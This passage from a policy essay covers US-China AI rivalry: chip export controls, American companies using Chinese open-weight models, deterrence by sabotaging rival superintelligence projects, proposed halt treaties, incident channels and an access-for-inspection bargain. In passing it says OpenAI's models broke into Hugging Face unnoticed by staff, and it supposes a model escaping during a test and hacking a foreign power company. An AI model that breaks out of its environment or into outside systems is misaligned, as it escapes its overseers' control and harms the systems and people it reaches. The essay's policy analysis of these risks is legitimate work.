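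That is in tension with another American aim, since a 2025 executive order promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models. Those packages are meant to win customers in places such as Jakarta, where buyers may have to wait for a licence. The security case for the rule is still stronger than the case for the old satellite controls, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and no other country yet makes enough good ones. That case will weaken as Huawei's chips improve, so the rule ought to have a review date.

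### American companies use Chinese models

In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that Chinese open-weight models had become widespread in the American economy. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

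These figures can mislead in both directions. OpenRouter's records leave out companies that run a model on their own computers. But closed models accounted for 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so customers seem to pay for a closed model when the task is valuable and use a cheap one for other tasks.

Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Uren finds their evidence of danger thin, because their report warns of problems that ordinary security tests might not detect, and any model could have such problems. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted, a sensible precaution with American models too. A general ban on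 Chinese models would be harder to defend. According to Outlook India, Chan thinks it could conflict with the First Amendment because the models are freely available online.

Domestic restrictions can deepen dependence on Chinese models. In a July statement, the House Committee on Homeland Security worried that American cyber defenders would have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Washington's secret review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*. If so, officials examine Anthropic's models, which they could get switched off in an afternoon, but don't examine Chinese open-weight models, which they have no way to switch off.

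The committees also propose a national effort to build American open-weight models. This would give companies a supplier they trust more, but it wouldn't reduce the danger of misuse, because a criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. The effort makes most sense for models slightly less capable than the best open ones already available, because releasing them adds almost no risk. Cursor has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models even without a ban (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

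Foreign customers worry about losing access to American models. Two days after Fable 5 went offline in June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against overreliance on certain models, and the research firm Gartner told its clients to treat sudden government intervention as a business risk. The European Union's programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology began before the shutdown, so the shutdown can't have caused it. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls Chinese models an attractive backup for some uses, but adds that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or making chips. So far the evidence consists of warnings, and nobody has shown how many customers left.

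### Sabotage, a halt, or two tracks

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by spying, then by cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. Because each side knows this, the threat should deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and also propose controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

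The threat applies only to a bid for dominance, so in principle it leaves civilian AI alone. But the same data centre might be used both to train a superintelligence and to read hospital scans. The paper suggests building large data centres away from cities, which would protect people living nearby from an attack but would not protect patients who rely on the data centre.

The main objection to deterrence is that each side must be able to see how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a breakthrough in training methods may leave no visible trace. OpenAI's staff didn't notice when the company's own models broke into Hugging Face, so a foreign spy would struggle to judge how close OpenAI was to superintelligence. A government could strike too late, or attack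 a harmless project by mistake and start a war. More openness would make these mistakes less likely, but in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams take bigger risks when they know how close the race is.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt dangerous AI development worldwide. People who think a halt now would be a mistake might still want the option in case evidence of the danger grows.

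Using the switch would require giving up far more than building it would. MIRI's later draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, a limit about 47 times stricter than the American chip rule's, and would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed to a third each year, a permitted run in four years would match one of about 8 × 10^25 operations today, so the draft restricts some research as well. Patients could keep the diagnostic tools they already have, but they would wait indefinitely for better ones. The treaty would be worth that loss only to someone who thinks the danger is very high. A government that controlled every chip could also use that control for other purposes.

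Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the United States should both compete and cooperate with China. They doubt that America can keep advanced AI to itself, since China has plenty of skilled engineers and export controls only delay its access to computing power. They also warn that Beijing might cut corners on safety, or worse, if it saw American AI as a threat to its rule. The two countries could compete over products and chips but agree on guardrails against disasters that would hurt both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with arms control and hotlines.

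Brundage and Werner's most practical idea is for Washington to pay for large-scale repairs to open-source software, which would require no agreement with China. The repairs would protect Chinese as well as American users without giving away military secrets. They admit that other kinds of cooperation are harder to separate from competition. For example, a method for keeping an AI system under control also makes it more useful to an army. A government that tightens chip controls while offering reassurance also shouldn't expect its rival to be convinced.

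### What have governments agreed?

The two governments have started on something like this. Axios reported that in September 2026 Washington announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, the same month as the new chip rule. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

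Human control is of little use if the person has no time to disagree. The incident channel looks more useful. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for a deliberate American attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. The channel places no burden on civilian users and doesn't require either side to inspect the other.

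The United Nations works more slowly and with more countries. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss AI regulation, but left military uses out of both. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. They haven't decided whether the rules will be binding, and they have given themselves two years to write them, while open-weight developers currently take about three months to catch up with the frontier.

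### Access in exchange for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a similar bargain for AI. A group of countries led by the United States would regulate frontier models at home, share the benefits with other members, and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A member country's hospitals, for example, would get reliable access to good models, and its government would accept safety checks on any large data centre.

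Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% efficiency, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so inspectors who came every three months might miss the whole run. They would need records from the machines, and companies would worry that the records would reveal trade secrets. Inspectors also could not find a stolen copy of a model on a hard drive.

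Free models weaken a bargain that offers countries closed models and chips in return for accepting conditions. A country that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today would gain only models that are a few months ahead and the chips to run them, so the chips are the more valuable part of the bargain. The bargain would also fail if China supplied the same things without conditions, just as India found another supplier when Canada cut it off. Both leading countries would have to agree on common terms, much as nuclear exporters did after India's test.

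Countries outside the leading two would influence the result. Moonshot is already trying to rent more computing power in Europe, so a bargain that excluded Europe would leave a large gap. Those countries also have reason to doubt an American promise of access. In June the European Union lost its chance to use Mythos within days of getting it, and Canada's hospitals lost Fable 5. A supplier could make the promise more believable by keeping a slightly older model running for hospitals and utilities whenever it withdraws a new one, and by giving its partners a vote on how long the withdrawal lasts.
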